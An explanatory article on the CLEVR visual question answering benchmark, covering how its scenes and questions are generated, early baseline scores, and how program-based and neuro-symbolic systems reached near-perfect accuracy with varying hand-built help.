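# What near-perfect scores on the CLEVR visual reasoning benchmark show, and what they do not

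## The CLEVR dataset and how its questions are made

CLEVR (Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning) is a benchmark for visual question answering (VQA), the task of giving a short answer to a question about an image. Its images are computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and a typical question is "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" Software generated both the scenes and the questions, so every answer follows from a complete description of the scene. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues at Stanford University and Facebook AI Research introduced the dataset in *CLEVR* (2016) to find out which kinds of reasoning VQA systems could manage.

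In the first experiments on CLEVR, the best system answered 68.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. Within two years, several systems had scored between 97% and 99.8%. How much such a score shows depends on what the questions require, which depends largely on two design choices: how to define "left" and "behind", and which questions to discard.

### Why the authors wanted a diagnostic test

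By 2016 researchers had several VQA datasets, most of which paired photographs with questions that people had written. Johnson and colleagues saw two faults in them. First, a question about a photograph may require object recognition, counting, comparison and some knowledge of how the world works, so a wrong answer gives little indication of which part failed. Second, the datasets had question-conditional bias, meaning regularities that let a system guess the answer from the question alone. For example, people tend to ask about the ground when there is snow on it, so a system that has learned this pattern can answer "What covers the ground?" without using the picture. Many elaborate VQA methods of the time scored only slightly better than simple baselines, which made it hard to believe that they were doing much reasoning.

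The name, pronounced "clever", refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. Observers found that Hans was reacting to cues from the people around him. Johnson and colleagues thought a statistical learner could similarly give the right answers without any reasoning.

CLEVR's designers addressed these problems by using artificial scenes. These contain only what the designers put there, so common sense about snow or kitchens doesn't help. Simple shapes keep recognition easy, which should leave reasoning as the main source of error. Software keeps an exact record of each scene and question, so researchers can sort a system's mistakes by the kind of reasoning involved. An earlier dataset called SHAPES also used artificial scenes, but its 15,616 questions included only 244 different ones, while CLEVR has more than 850,000.

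### Scenes, and the meaning of "left" and "behind"

A CLEVR scene has three to ten objects on flat ground. Each object is a small or large cube, sphere or cylinder, made of shiny "metal" or matte "rubber". It has one of eight colours: gray, red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan or yellow. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object. The generator picks the objects and their positions at random, and the 3D graphics program Blender renders the picture. The generator also shifts the camera and lights slightly at random for each image.

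According to *CLEVR Image Generation*, the notes that accompany the rendering code, at least 100 pixels of every object must be visible, and the centres of any two objects must be a minimum distance apart. If the code cannot find a valid position for an object after a set number of attempts, it clears the scene and starts again.

The generator saves a scene graph with each picture, listing the objects and their attributes, positions and relations. The scene graph contains all the information needed to answer any CLEVR question about the picture. A researcher can give a system the scene graph instead of the picture, which amounts to giving it what Johnson and colleagues call "perfect sight".

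The relations in the graph need a definition, and in ordinary speech "left" and "behind" do not have a tidy one. Their meaning shifts with viewpoint and context. Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to generate questions that respected these shifts, so they settled on a geometric rule. Take the direction in which the camera points and remove its vertical part, so that it lies flat along the ground. Call this direction *b*, for "behind". If object A stands at ground position *p* and object B at ground position *q*, then:

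B is behind A exactly when (*q* − *p*) · *b* > 0.

The dot product measures how much further along *b* object B is than object A. If it is negative, B is in front of A. Left and right work the same way. If *l* points to the camera's left along the ground, B is left of A exactly when (*q* − *p*) · *l* > 0, and right of A when this product is negative.

This rule would cause problems for two almost level objects, because no one looking at the picture could tell which was further back. The rendering code therefore keeps every pair of objects apart by at least a set margin in both the left/right and front/back directions. *CLEVR Image Generation* measures this margin on the ground plane, while Johnson and colleagues describe it as a gap between the objects' centres in the image. The difference is small, but only a margin on the ground guarantees that the two dot products are not close to zero.

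Under this definition, exactly one of "left" and "right" holds for any two objects, and exactly one of "behind" and "in front". If B is left of A and C is left of B, then C is left of A. So all the spatial relations in a scene are determined by two orders, one from left to right and one from front to back. "Left of the cube" covers every object that comes before the cube in the left-to-right order, at any distance, including objects that most people would describe as behind the cube and only slightly to one side. CLEVR has no "next to", "between", "on" or "inside", and it uses only the camera's viewpoint.

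The order of objects on the ground can also differ from their order in the image, because perspective pulls distant objects towards the middle. For example, an object two units left of the camera's line of sight and twelve units away is further left on the ground than one that is a unit and a half left and six units away, but it appears closer to the centre of the image. Positions read straight off the image therefore approximate the CLEVR rule well but not exactly.

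Besides spatial relations, CLEVR has one other kind, the same-attribute relation. It holds between two objects that share a size, colour, material or shape, as in a question about "the cube that is the same size as the sphere".

### Questions as programs

Every CLEVR question exists both as an English sentence and as a functional program, a sequence or tree of basic operations that computes the answer from the scene graph. For "How many blue cubes are there?", the program takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the blue ones, keeps the cubes among those, and counts them.

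The supplement to *CLEVR* lists 26 basic functions. Each accepts and returns values of particular types: a single object, a set of objects, a whole number from 0 to 10, yes or no, or an attribute such as "red" or "large".

| Function | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `scene` | nothing | the set of all objects |
| `filter_size`, `filter_color`, `filter_material`, `filter_shape` | a set and an attribute value | the members of the set with that value |
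| `unique` | a set | its only member, or an error |
| `relate` | one object and a spatial relation | the set of objects in that relation to it |
| `same_size`, `same_color`, `same_material`, `same_shape` | one object | the other objects that share the attribute |
| `AND`, `OR` | two sets | their intersection or union |
| `count` | a set | a number |
| `exist` | a set | yes or no |
| `query_size`, `query_color`, `query_material`, `query_shape` | one object | its value for the attribute |
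| `equal_integer`, `less_than`, `greater_than` | two numbers | yes or no |
| `equal_size`, `equal_color`, `equal_material`, `equal_shape` | two attribute values | yes or no |

Programs use `unique` often because of the functions' types. Filtering returns a set, but `relate` and the query functions take a single object. To find what is behind the red cube, a program must first filter for red cubes and then apply `unique` to get the one object in that set. `unique` corresponds to the word "the" in "the red cube", and it fails unless the set has exactly one member.

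Programs are laid out as chains or trees. In a chain, each step feeds the next, as in a question about the cubes right of the sphere that is left of the red thing. In a tree, two branches run separately and then join. Counting the cubes that are both right of the sphere and left of the red thing needs a tree, with `AND` joining the branches. Programs can have up to 20 functions.

The last function to run determines the question's type. Queries about one object's size, colour, material or shape make up about 36% of the dataset and counting questions 24%. Another 16% compare an attribute of two objects, 13% ask whether something exists, and about 8% compare two counts. Spatial relations are used to pick out objects within these types and don't form a separate type, so a system's score on colour queries, for example, combines questions that involve "left" or "behind" with questions that do not.

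### From templates to a million questions

The basic functions could combine into endlessly many programs, most of which would make very odd English. Johnson and colleagues limited the choice to 90 question families, each with one program template and an average of four sentence templates that express it. They wrote one or two sentence templates per family themselves and paid crowdworkers to rephrase them.

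A template has slots for attributes and relations. If the generator puts "red" in the colour slot of "How many COLOUR MATERIAL things are there?" and leaves the material slot empty, the question becomes "How many red things are there?" and the matching program has no material filter. The generator also uses synonyms, so a sphere may be called a "ball", a cube a "block", and a metal object "shiny" or "metallic". According to *CLEVR Question Generation*, the notes for the question code, some phrases are optional, and the generator keeps or drops "that is" in "the cube that is left of the sphere" with equal probability.

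Constraints prevent questions whose wording reveals the answer. When a question family asks for an object's size, the size slot for that object has to stay empty. Otherwise, the generator would produce questions like "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" When a family compares two counts, the two descriptions must refer to different sets of objects, which rules out asking whether there are as many spheres as balls.

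Most ways of filling the slots produce bad questions, and Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The question "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is ill-posed if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, because it has no single answer. It is degenerate if the scene contains only one cube, because a system can then answer it correctly while ignoring the sphere. A test full of degenerate questions would appear to require spatial relations, but a system could ignore them.

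The generator fills a template's slots by depth-first search, because trying combinations at random and discarding the bad ones would take far too long. The largest templates have 19 slots, the number needed to describe four objects by four attributes each and link them with three relations. Each attribute slot may be empty, so one object has 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 possible descriptions, and four objects with three relations allow roughly 700 billion combinations. The search fills a few slots at a time, runs the unfinished program on the scene graph, and abandons a set of choices as soon as it cannot lead to a valid question. If the scene has no sphere, for example, the search skips every way of completing "the cube right of the sphere".

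The last filter is for bias. Johnson and colleagues used rejection sampling, discarding some candidate questions to make each family's possible answers occur about equally often. All questions in a family have similar wording, so if most of them had the answer "yes", the wording alone would be a clue.

Justin Johnson has posted a version of the question generator online, under the user name jcjohnson, that includes specific thresholds for this step. The script also has settings for a dataset of photographs, so it may differ in places from the code used to make the released questions. It counts the answers within each question family and rejects a new question if its answer is already more than 10% ahead of the runner-up, or more than five times as common as the median answer. The 10% limit keeps "yes" and "no" nearly level. It restricts counting questions much less, because two or three small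 numbers can stay level with each other and well ahead of the rest of the eleven possible answers. Johnson and colleagues likewise write that, for counting, their sampler pushes towards equal frequencies without enforcing them.

The jcjohnson script allows some exceptions to the ban on degenerate questions. When it chooses a relation and a description to go with it, the relation may exclude nothing in up to a tenth of the available options. The code contains no explanation, but a plausible reason is that if relations were always necessary, the phrase "the cube right of the sphere" would reveal that the scene had more than one cube.

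The target was ten questions per image, but the generator produced fewer for a few images, so the 100,000 images have 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are distinct. The training set has 70,000 images and 699,989 questions, the validation set (for tuning a system before its final test) has 15,000 images and 149,991 questions, and the test set has 15,000 images and 149,988 questions. About 17,000 of the test questions also appear in the training set, with different images. The project page, *CLEVR* (2017), offers scene graphs, programs and answers for the training and validation images, and a separate set called CoGenT that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and test.

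In the standard CLEVR dataset, training and test questions come from the same 90 families, and training and test scenes come from the same random process, so CLEVR is an in-distribution test. The test scenes are new, and so is the wording of most test questions, but both are of the same kinds as in training.

### One question from start to finish

A small scene shows how the parts fit together. Let the first coordinate of each position increase towards the camera's right and the second increase away from the camera, so that "right" is the direction (1, 0) and "behind" is (0, 1). The scene has four objects:

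- a small red metal cube at (−2, −1)
- a large gray metal cylinder at (1, 2)
- a small blue rubber sphere at (3, 1)
- a large green rubber sphere at (0, −3)

From left to right the order is cube, green sphere, cylinder, blue sphere. From front to back it is green sphere, cube, blue sphere, cylinder. The question is "What color is the sphere that is right of the metal thing that is behind the cube?" Its program, written from the outside in, is:

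`query_color(unique(filter_shape(sphere, relate(right, unique(filter_material(metal, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cube, scene())))))))))`

The innermost function runs first.

| Step | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | cube, cylinder, blue sphere, green sphere |
| 2 | `filter_shape`: cube | a set containing only the cube |
| 3 | `unique` | the cube |
| 4 | `relate`: behind | cylinder and blue sphere, whose second coordinates (2 and 1) exceed the cube's −1 |
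| 5 | `filter_material`: metal | a set containing only the cylinder |
| 6 | `unique` | the cylinder |
| 7 | `relate`: right | a set containing only the blue sphere, whose first coordinate (3) exceeds the cylinder's 1 |
| 8 | `filter_shape`: sphere | the same set |
| 9 | `unique` | the blue sphere |
| 10 | `query_color` | blue |

Step 4 applies the formula by subtracting the cube's position from that of every other object. For the cylinder, the difference is (3, 3) and its dot product with (0, 1) is 3, which is positive, so the cylinder is behind the cube. For the green sphere, the difference is (2, −2) and the dot product is −2, so the sphere is in front of the cube.

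The question is well-posed, because `unique` finds exactly one object each time. It is also not degenerate, because without "behind the cube", "the metal thing" could be the cube or the cylinder, and without "right of the metal thing", both spheres would fit. A system that recognised every object but took the cube to be the metal thing would find both spheres to the right of it and have to guess between blue and green. Step 8 removes nothing in this scene. Programs commonly include a function that doesn't affect the answer in a particular scene.

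### How people and the first models scored

To measure a human baseline, Johnson and colleagues gave 5,500 random questions from the test set to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer was correct for 92.6% of the questions. With that many questions, the sampling error is less than one percentage point either way.

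The 92.6% human score comes from three hurried people voting on each answer, which is probably a little more accurate than one hurried person and less accurate than one careful person. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) report the same figure in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* and break it down by question type. People did best at comparing the colours of two objects (98%) and naming an object's size (97%). They did worst at counting (86.7%) and judging whether two counts are equal (79%), where a moment's inattention can produce a wrong answer. Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements with the geometric rule for "behind", but the scores by question type don't separate those from slips. Whatever caused the human errors, a system that read the picture perfectly and ran the right program would score 100%, because the answer key comes straight from the scene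 graph.

Six automatic methods were run on the same test. The simplest ignored the image and gave the most common training answer for each question type. Another used only the question, which it processed with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that takes in a sentence word by word. The other four combined the question with image features from a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained to classify photographs. The most successful of these four added spatial attention, which gives some regions of the image more weight than others depending on the question.

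Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues report the overall scores in the conference version of *CLEVR*. In a later paper, Johnson and colleagues reran four of the methods and got slightly higher scores.

| Method | Uses the image | 2016 paper | 2017 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer per question type | no | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| LSTM | no | 46.8% | 47.0% |
| CNN with averaged word vectors | yes | 48.4% | – |
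| CNN and LSTM | yes | 52.3% | 54.3% |
| CNN and LSTM, multimodal pooling | yes | 51.4% | – |
| CNN and LSTM, spatial attention | yes | 68.5% | 69.8% |
| People (majority of three) | yes | 92.6% | – |

A method that never sees the image still answers more than 40% of questions correctly, largely because so many have only two or three possible answers. Compared with that baseline, three of the four methods with access to the image gained very little from it.

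The attention model's 68.5% accuracy also averages very uneven results. According to Johnson and colleagues, it answered between 81% and 88% of attribute queries correctly, depending on the attribute, but only 52% of counting questions. When a question asked whether two objects had the same colour or size, it did about as well as random guessing. So it could often find an object and name its colour but could not compare that colour with another object's. Johnson and colleagues built the dataset to reveal this kind of weakness, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

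Johnson and colleagues stress in their introduction that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself". They point out that a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on the test but be of no use on real images. They advise researchers to use CLEVR together with other VQA datasets.

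## Systems that turn a question into a program

The first systems tested on CLEVR used one fixed network for every question. Other researchers built a new network for each question out of small reusable parts. This approach suits CLEVR well because its questions already exist as functional programs. Six systems of this kind appeared between 2015 and 2019, and their best CLEVR scores rose from 72.1% to 99.8%. The systems differ in how much they learned from data and how much their designers supplied, and accuracy does not measure this difference.

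### Neural module networks

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, noted that questions share parts. For example, "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" both require finding the dog. The researchers therefore trained a collection of neural modules, small networks that each perform one operation, and connected them in a different arrangement, or layout, for each question.

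Most of these modules work with attention maps. An attention map is a grid laid over the image, with a number in each cell for how relevant that part of the image is. There are five types of module:

- `attend` takes the image and produces an attention map, for example one with high values on red things.
- `re-attend` takes an attention map and shifts it, for example upwards for "above".
- `combine` merges two attention maps, for example by keeping the areas that are high in both.
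- `classify` takes the image and an attention map and gives an answer such as a colour.
- `measure` takes only an attention map and gives an answer such as "yes" or a number.

For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one `attend` module finds the red shapes and another finds the circles. A `re-attend` module shifts attention from the circles to the area above them, `combine` keeps the overlap between that area and the red shapes, and `measure` checks whether there is any overlap.

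The `attend[red]` module is trained only on images, questions and answers. It learns to find red things because the same module is used in every question that mentions red, and finding red things is the one behaviour that helps with all of them. On the SHAPES dataset, where every answer is yes or no, the network answered 90.6% of questions correctly, while always giving the more common answer would score 63.0%. It also scored 89.7% on questions that need six modules after training only on questions that need fewer.

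The layouts came from outside the network. The Stanford Parser, a general-purpose program for analysing English grammar, identified how the words in a question relate to each other, and hand-written rules turned part of that analysis into a layout. Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses of questions about photographs and judged 80–90% of the parses to be correct for questions about simple properties. Parses of harder questions were more likely to be wrong. For example, "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" became `be(people, likely)`.

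### Why the parser failed on CLEVR

CLEVR questions are much longer than most questions about photographs. Johnson and colleagues tried a later version of module networks on CLEVR. This version builds several candidate layouts from a parse of the question and learns to choose between them. If its rules extract nothing usable from the question, it uses a default layout that ignores the question's structure. In samples of 10,000 questions each, it used the default for 7.8% of questions about photographs and 28.9% of CLEVR questions.

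Even when the rules found something, they often missed essential parts of the question. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?" they picked out "material", "purple" and "big" but left out the cylinder. For "Are there more small blue spheres than tiny green things?" they picked out "blue" and "sphere" but missed the green things and the comparison between two numbers. The short question "The tiny cube has what color?" also ended up with the default layout, so length was not the only problem.

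Johnson and colleagues therefore left module networks out of their comparison. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) later tested the original modules on CLEVR, replacing the parser's layouts with ones made from CLEVR's own programs. The modules scored 72.1% overall and only 52.5% on counting questions. They still failed on more than a quarter of the questions when they had suitable layouts, so the parser was not the only weakness.

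### Learning the layout

Hu and colleagues' own system, End-to-End Module Networks, learns to predict layouts without a parser. One LSTM reads the question and a second outputs a list of module names. Each module comes after the modules that supply its inputs, so the list alone determines how they connect.

The example question from the previous section shows how this works: "What color is the sphere that is right of the metal thing that is behind the cube?" The scene had a red metal cube, a gray metal cylinder, a blue rubber sphere and a green rubber sphere, and the answer was blue. With Hu and colleagues' modules, a suitable layout would be:

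`find`, `relocate`, `filter`, `relocate`, `filter`, `describe`

Here `find` marks the cube, `relocate` moves the attention to whatever is behind it, and `filter` keeps the metal cylinder. The next `relocate` moves the attention to the right of the cylinder, `filter` keeps the blue sphere, and `describe` outputs its colour.

Each module gets the shape to find or the direction to move from the question's words, because the list does not specify them. Learned weights determine how much each word counts. The two `relocate` steps are the same module, but the first should give most weight to "behind" and the second to "right".

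The designers added each grid cell's horizontal and vertical position to its image features, so a module does not have to infer the cell's location. They also hard-coded `and` to take the smaller of two values in each cell, and `or` to take the larger.

Learning to predict layouts is hard because the system has to choose between whole modules. Ordinary training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, but a choice between `find` and `relocate` can't be adjusted slightly. Hu and colleagues therefore used trial and error. The system samples a layout, tries to answer the question with it, and makes that layout more or less likely depending on the result. Trained this way from scratch, the system reached 69.0% on CLEVR, about the same as the best baseline in the original CLEVR experiments. It still did little better than chance when asked whether two objects shared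 an attribute. The same method reached 96.2% on SHAPES, which has far fewer kinds of question.

The researchers got better results by first giving the system examples to copy. They wrote rules that convert CLEVR's programs into layouts, and training the system to copy these gave 78.9%. Trial and error from that starting point raised the score to 83.7%, with the largest gain on comparing colours (from 52.5% to 82.8%). In one case, the system had learned to insert an extra `filter` that removed the background before a comparison. Although the system's name includes "end-to-end", its best version depended on CLEVR's programs for training.

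### A program generator trained with REINFORCE

The 2017 system from Johnson and colleagues has two parts. A program generator translates the question into a CLEVR functional program, and an execution engine runs the program on the image with neural modules. Like Hu and colleagues' layout predictor, the generator is a pair of LSTMs, but it writes the outermost function first. For the example question, the correct output is:

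`query_color`, `unique`, `filter_shape[sphere]`, `relate[right]`, `unique`, `filter_material[metal]`, `relate[behind]`, `unique`, `filter_shape[cube]`, `scene`

Each function takes a fixed number of inputs, so the system can turn the list of functions back into a tree. The system fills any gaps with `scene` if the list is too short and ignores the leftover functions if it is too long.

The execution engine has a separate module for each function, including one for `relate[right]` and another for `relate[behind]`. Every module with one input has the same design, a residual block. It has two convolutional layers, which recompute each grid cell from the cell and its neighbours, and a connection that adds the block's input to the result. Modules with two inputs merge them first. Johnson and colleagues wrote no rules for what "right", "unique" or even "and" should do, so the modules have to learn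 these operations.

The modules pass each other a 14 × 14 grid with 128 numbers in every cell. This format puts few limits on what they can pass on, but it also keeps a person from reading directly from the grid which objects the system has selected after, say, `relate[behind]`. The last module's output goes to a classifier, which picks "blue" from the list of possible answers.

Training has three stages when only some of the programs are available:

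1. The generator learns from a small set of questions with their correct programs.
2. The generator stays fixed while the modules learn from all the questions and answers, using the programs that the generator writes.
3. Both parts train together on questions and answers alone, using REINFORCE.

REINFORCE is a general method for learning by trial and error, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For a given question, the generator assigns a probability P(*z*) to every possible program *z*. The system draws a program at random according to these probabilities, runs it, and gets a reward *r*(*z*) of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The goal is to make the expected reward, Σ P(*z*) *r*(*z*), as large as possible. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights:

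∇ Σ P(*z*) *r*(*z*) = Σ P(*z*) *r*(*z*) ∇log P(*z*)

The identity ∇P = P ∇log P lets the system write the gradient of its expected reward as an average over programs drawn from P. It can then estimate that gradient from a single sampled program *z*, as *r*(*z*) ∇log P(*z*). It never has to calculate how a small change in a program would affect the answer, which would make no sense because the choice is between whole functions.

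Johnson and colleagues subtract a running average of recent rewards from each new reward to reduce the noise in these estimates. If the average is 0.8, a right answer counts as 0.2 and makes the program that produced it slightly more likely, while a wrong answer counts as −0.8 and makes its program much less likely.

With REINFORCE, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a completely wrong program earns the full reward on a yes/no question about half the time. The problem is worse early in training, when the generator has not yet learned what the functions do and the modules are being trained on programs that may not match the question. Johnson and colleagues therefore begin training with some correct programs.

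The system did not need very many programs for training. It answered 88.6% of questions correctly when trained on 9,000 programs, 95.4% with 18,000 and 96.9% with all 700,000. Since CLEVR has about 450,000 different programs, the generator could not have reached 95.4% just by memorising the 18,000 it had seen. But all the programs come from 90 question families, so 18,000 programs provide an average of 200 examples per family.

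### Attention maps that people can read

In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) wanted to match Johnson and colleagues' accuracy with modules that people could inspect. They kept the program generator and redesigned the modules. Until the final steps of a program, the modules pass each other only an attention map, or mask, with one number between 0 and 1 in each cell. People can overlay this mask on the picture to see what the system has selected.

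For the example question, `Attention[cube]` should produce a mask that is bright on the red cube and dark elsewhere. `Relate[behind]` turns this into a mask that covers the area behind the cube. `Attention[metal]` multiplies the image features by that mask to remove everything outside the area, then finds the metal cylinder. After `Relate[right]` and `Attention[sphere]`, only the blue sphere should be bright. `Query[color]` then extracts the sphere's colour as a block of features, which is harder to inspect than a mask, and passes it to a classifier.

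Each kind of module is designed for its job. `And` takes the smaller of two values in each cell and `Or` takes the larger, as in Hu and colleagues' system, so neither has learned parameters. `Relate` has to cover long distances across the image, because an object can be "right of" another at any distance. Its convolutional layers skip cells, with gaps that grow from layer to layer, and together reach 16 cells in every direction, enough to cross the 14 × 14 grid. The two layers in one of Johnson and colleagues' modules reach only two cells.

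The first version scored 98.7%. Its masks showed faint patches on the empty background, and the researchers saw that the grid was too coarse to separate nearby objects. They added a small penalty for unnecessary attention and doubled the grid's resolution to 28 × 28, which raised the score to 99.1%. The improvement came from the finer grid, since the penalty alone lowered the score to 98.5%. Over five training runs, the final version averaged 99.1% with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points.

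Mascharka and colleagues also used 10,000 new questions to measure how often the centre of an `Attention` module's attended area fell on the right object.

| Version | Accuracy on CLEVR | Precision of masks | Recall of masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 98.7% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| With penalty | 98.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| With penalty and finer grid | 99.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Precision is the share of attended areas that were correct, and recall is the share of correct objects that the masks covered. Most of the first version's errors were on the background, which later modules could ignore, and its precision on objects alone was 0.95. Still, one could not tell from its 98.7% accuracy that more than half of the areas in its masks were wrong.

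### A scene table and hand-written code

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (NS-VQA; Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) goes furthest in separating perception from the rest of the task. It uses neural networks to read the picture and the question, and ordinary Python code to find the answer.

The system first runs Mask R-CNN, a network that detects and outlines objects, to find each object and its size, colour, material and shape. A second network looks at each object together with the whole picture and estimates the object's coordinates. The result is a table. For the example scene it might look like this, with small errors in the positions:

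| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape | Left to right | Front to back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | red | metal | cube | −1.98 | −1.03 |
| 2 | large | gray | metal | cylinder | 1.04 | 1.97 |
| 3 | small | blue | rubber | sphere | 2.97 | 1.02 |
| 4 | large | green | rubber | sphere | 0.01 | −2.96 |

From this point on, the system does not use the picture. A program generator much like Johnson and colleagues' writes the program, and the code runs it on the table. The function for "behind" receives object 1 and returns objects 2 and 3. The metal filter keeps object 2, the function for "right" returns object 3, and the colour query returns "blue". Small errors in the coordinates rarely matter, because the CLEVR generator keeps objects a minimum distance apart in both directions. If the functions in a program do not fit together, the system guesses an answer at random.

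NS-VQA learns three things:

- It learns to detect objects and recognise their attributes, from 4,000 images with the outline and attributes of every object. CLEVR does not include outlines, so Yi and colleagues made these images themselves with the CLEVR software.
- It learns to estimate coordinates from the same 4,000 images, which come with the correct positions.
- It learns to translate questions into programs, first from 270 correct programs and then from questions and answers with REINFORCE.

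NS-VQA does not learn what any of its functions mean, because Yi and colleagues wrote the code for counting, comparing, combining sets and all four spatial relations. That makes it close to the hand-built system that CLEVR's creators warned about, although it still has to learn to detect the objects and interpret the questions.

The 270 programs consist of three from each of the 90 question families. The system scored 74.4% with one program per family, 89.5% with two and 99.8% with three. It can learn from so few examples largely because the code that runs the programs works without training, so a correct program always earns its reward if the scene table is right. In Johnson and colleagues' system, a correct program can still give a wrong answer because the modules that run it are not yet fully trained.

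Yi and colleagues also checked how often each system wrote the correct program. Trained on 9,000 programs, Johnson and colleagues' generator reproduced only about half of the correct programs, even though the system answered 88.6% of questions correctly. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two different programs can mean the same thing, but Yi and colleagues found long, wrong programs that happened to give the right answer. NS-VQA matched 88% of programs after training on 500. In one example, its program for finding the colour of the thing in front of the brown thing gave the correct answer despite including a pointless step that intersected the result with the set of all objects.

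### Learning without program labels

The 270 programs are not necessary either, if the designers provide other help. *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020) changed NS-VQA's question parser and trained the system without any correct programs. With REINFORCE alone, it scored 12.5%, far worse than always giving the most common answer for each question type. Random programs almost never run, so the system got almost no rewards to learn from.

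Adding a grammar that allows only programs whose functions fit together raised the score to 96.9%. Li and colleagues then replaced REINFORCE with back-search. When a program gives a wrong answer, back-search looks for a small change to the program that would have produced the right answer, and the system learns from the corrected program. This version scored 100%. They also gave the system a dictionary that connects keywords to functions, such as "how many" to `count`.

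*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, NS-CL, that learns the meanings of words like "red", "cube" and "left" from questions and answers, without correct programs or labels for colours and shapes. NS-CL represents each object as a list of numbers computed from the object's part of the image and the image as a whole. It also learns a list of numbers for each concept. To decide whether an object is a cube, it converts the object's numbers into a form that describes only shape, then measures how similar they are to the numbers for "cube". For "left" or "behind", it does the same with the numbers for a pair of objects.

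As in NS-VQA, the designers wrote the code that runs the programs, but here the code works with probabilities. In the example question, suppose the system gives the red cube a probability of 0.97 of being "the cube" and the cylinder a probability of 0.95 of being behind it. The cylinder's score after the "behind" step is then at least 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92. The metal filter takes the smaller of this score and the probability that the cylinder is metal. Because every step is arithmetic on probabilities, training can use a wrong final answer to adjust the concepts that led to it, so the system can learn what "behind" means without ever being given a correct position.

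NS-CL scored 98.9% after training on 5,000 images, and 99.2% with the full training set. Mao and colleagues describe it as learning from images, questions and answers only. A later overview, *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), similarly writes that it requires "no annotations on images". The technical details in the 2019 paper show that it had quite a lot of help:

- Its object detector trained on 4,000 CLEVR images with a box drawn around each object.
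- Hand-written rules identify which words in a question refer to concepts, and whether each is an attribute, a value such as "red", or a relation.
- Training starts with scenes of three objects and simple questions, and gets harder from there. The researchers sorted the questions by the depth of their programs, so they did use some information from the programs.
- The researchers added a new type of question, such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?"

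Training had to start with small scenes and simple questions. Without small scenes first, the system recognised objects no better than chance. It also never learned to answer simple questions reliably unless training started with them.

The added question type matters especially for spatial relations, which standard CLEVR never asks about directly. A filter always follows the relation, as in "the sphere that is right of the metal thing", and Mao and colleagues found that this made "left" and the other relations harder to learn. They report that NS-CL recognised colours, sizes, materials and shapes about 99% of the time but did less well on spatial relations.

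### Comparing the scores

The table lists each system's accuracy alongside the help it received. The scores for NS-VQA and NS-CL are from CLEVR's validation set, and the others are from the test set.

| System | Accuracy | Supervision beyond answers | Built in by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural module network, as tested by Hu and colleagues | 72.1% | Layouts made from CLEVR's programs | Module types; rules for making layouts |
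| End-to-End Module Networks, from scratch | 69.0% | None | Module types; `and` and `or`; grid positions |
| End-to-End Module Networks, starting from examples | 83.7% | About 700,000 programs | The same, plus rules for making layouts |
| Program generator and execution engine (Johnson and colleagues) | 88.6%, 95.4%, 96.9% | 9,000, 18,000 or 700,000 programs | List of functions and their number of inputs |
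| Transparency by Design | 99.1% | About 700,000 programs | List of functions; a design for each kind of module; `And` and `Or` |
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | 270 programs; 4,000 images with outlines, attributes and positions | Code for every function, including spatial relations |
| NS-CL | 98.9% (5,000 images), 99.2% (all images) | 4,000 images with boxes; program depth | Code for running programs; list of concept words; order of training; extra question type |

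Later papers often misreport the overall score of End-to-End Module Networks. The original paper gives 83.7%, but Mascharka and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both give 88.8%. The higher number is probably a copying error, because it matches the system's score for comparing attributes. Averaging the system's scores by question type, weighted by how common each type is, gives about 83.5%, close to the original figure.

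Transparency by Design had to learn how to count and what "right of" means, while NS-VQA's designers wrote code for both. The first two columns leave this out, so on their own they make NS-VQA look like a slightly better reasoner, with a score 0.7 percentage points higher. Whether running that code counts as reasoning is a separate question, but NS-VQA's score cannot be evidence that it learned to count or to interpret "right of".

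Program counts alone are also a misleading measure of supervision. NS-VQA used 270 programs and Transparency by Design used about 700,000, but NS-VQA needed complete descriptions of 4,000 scenes as well. The CLEVR software produces such descriptions automatically, whereas describing photographs in the same way would take people a great deal of work.

The effect of the built-in parts is easier to see with less training data. In a comparison by Mao and colleagues, NS-CL scored 99.2% and Transparency by Design 99.1% when trained on all of CLEVR's training images. With only 10% of the images, the systems scored 98.9% and 54.2%. Mao and colleagues explain the gap by saying that NS-CL has to learn only its concepts and how to interpret questions, while Transparency by Design also has to learn how to carry out operations such as counting.

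Systems with the same score can therefore have learned very different things about spatial relations. The modules in Johnson and colleagues' system and in Transparency by Design learned what "right of" means from the answers to training questions, with programs that indicated when to apply it. NS-CL also learned the meaning from answers, with help from an extra type of question. NS-VQA learned to estimate where objects are, then applied a hand-written rule for "right of".

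## Systems trained end to end without programs

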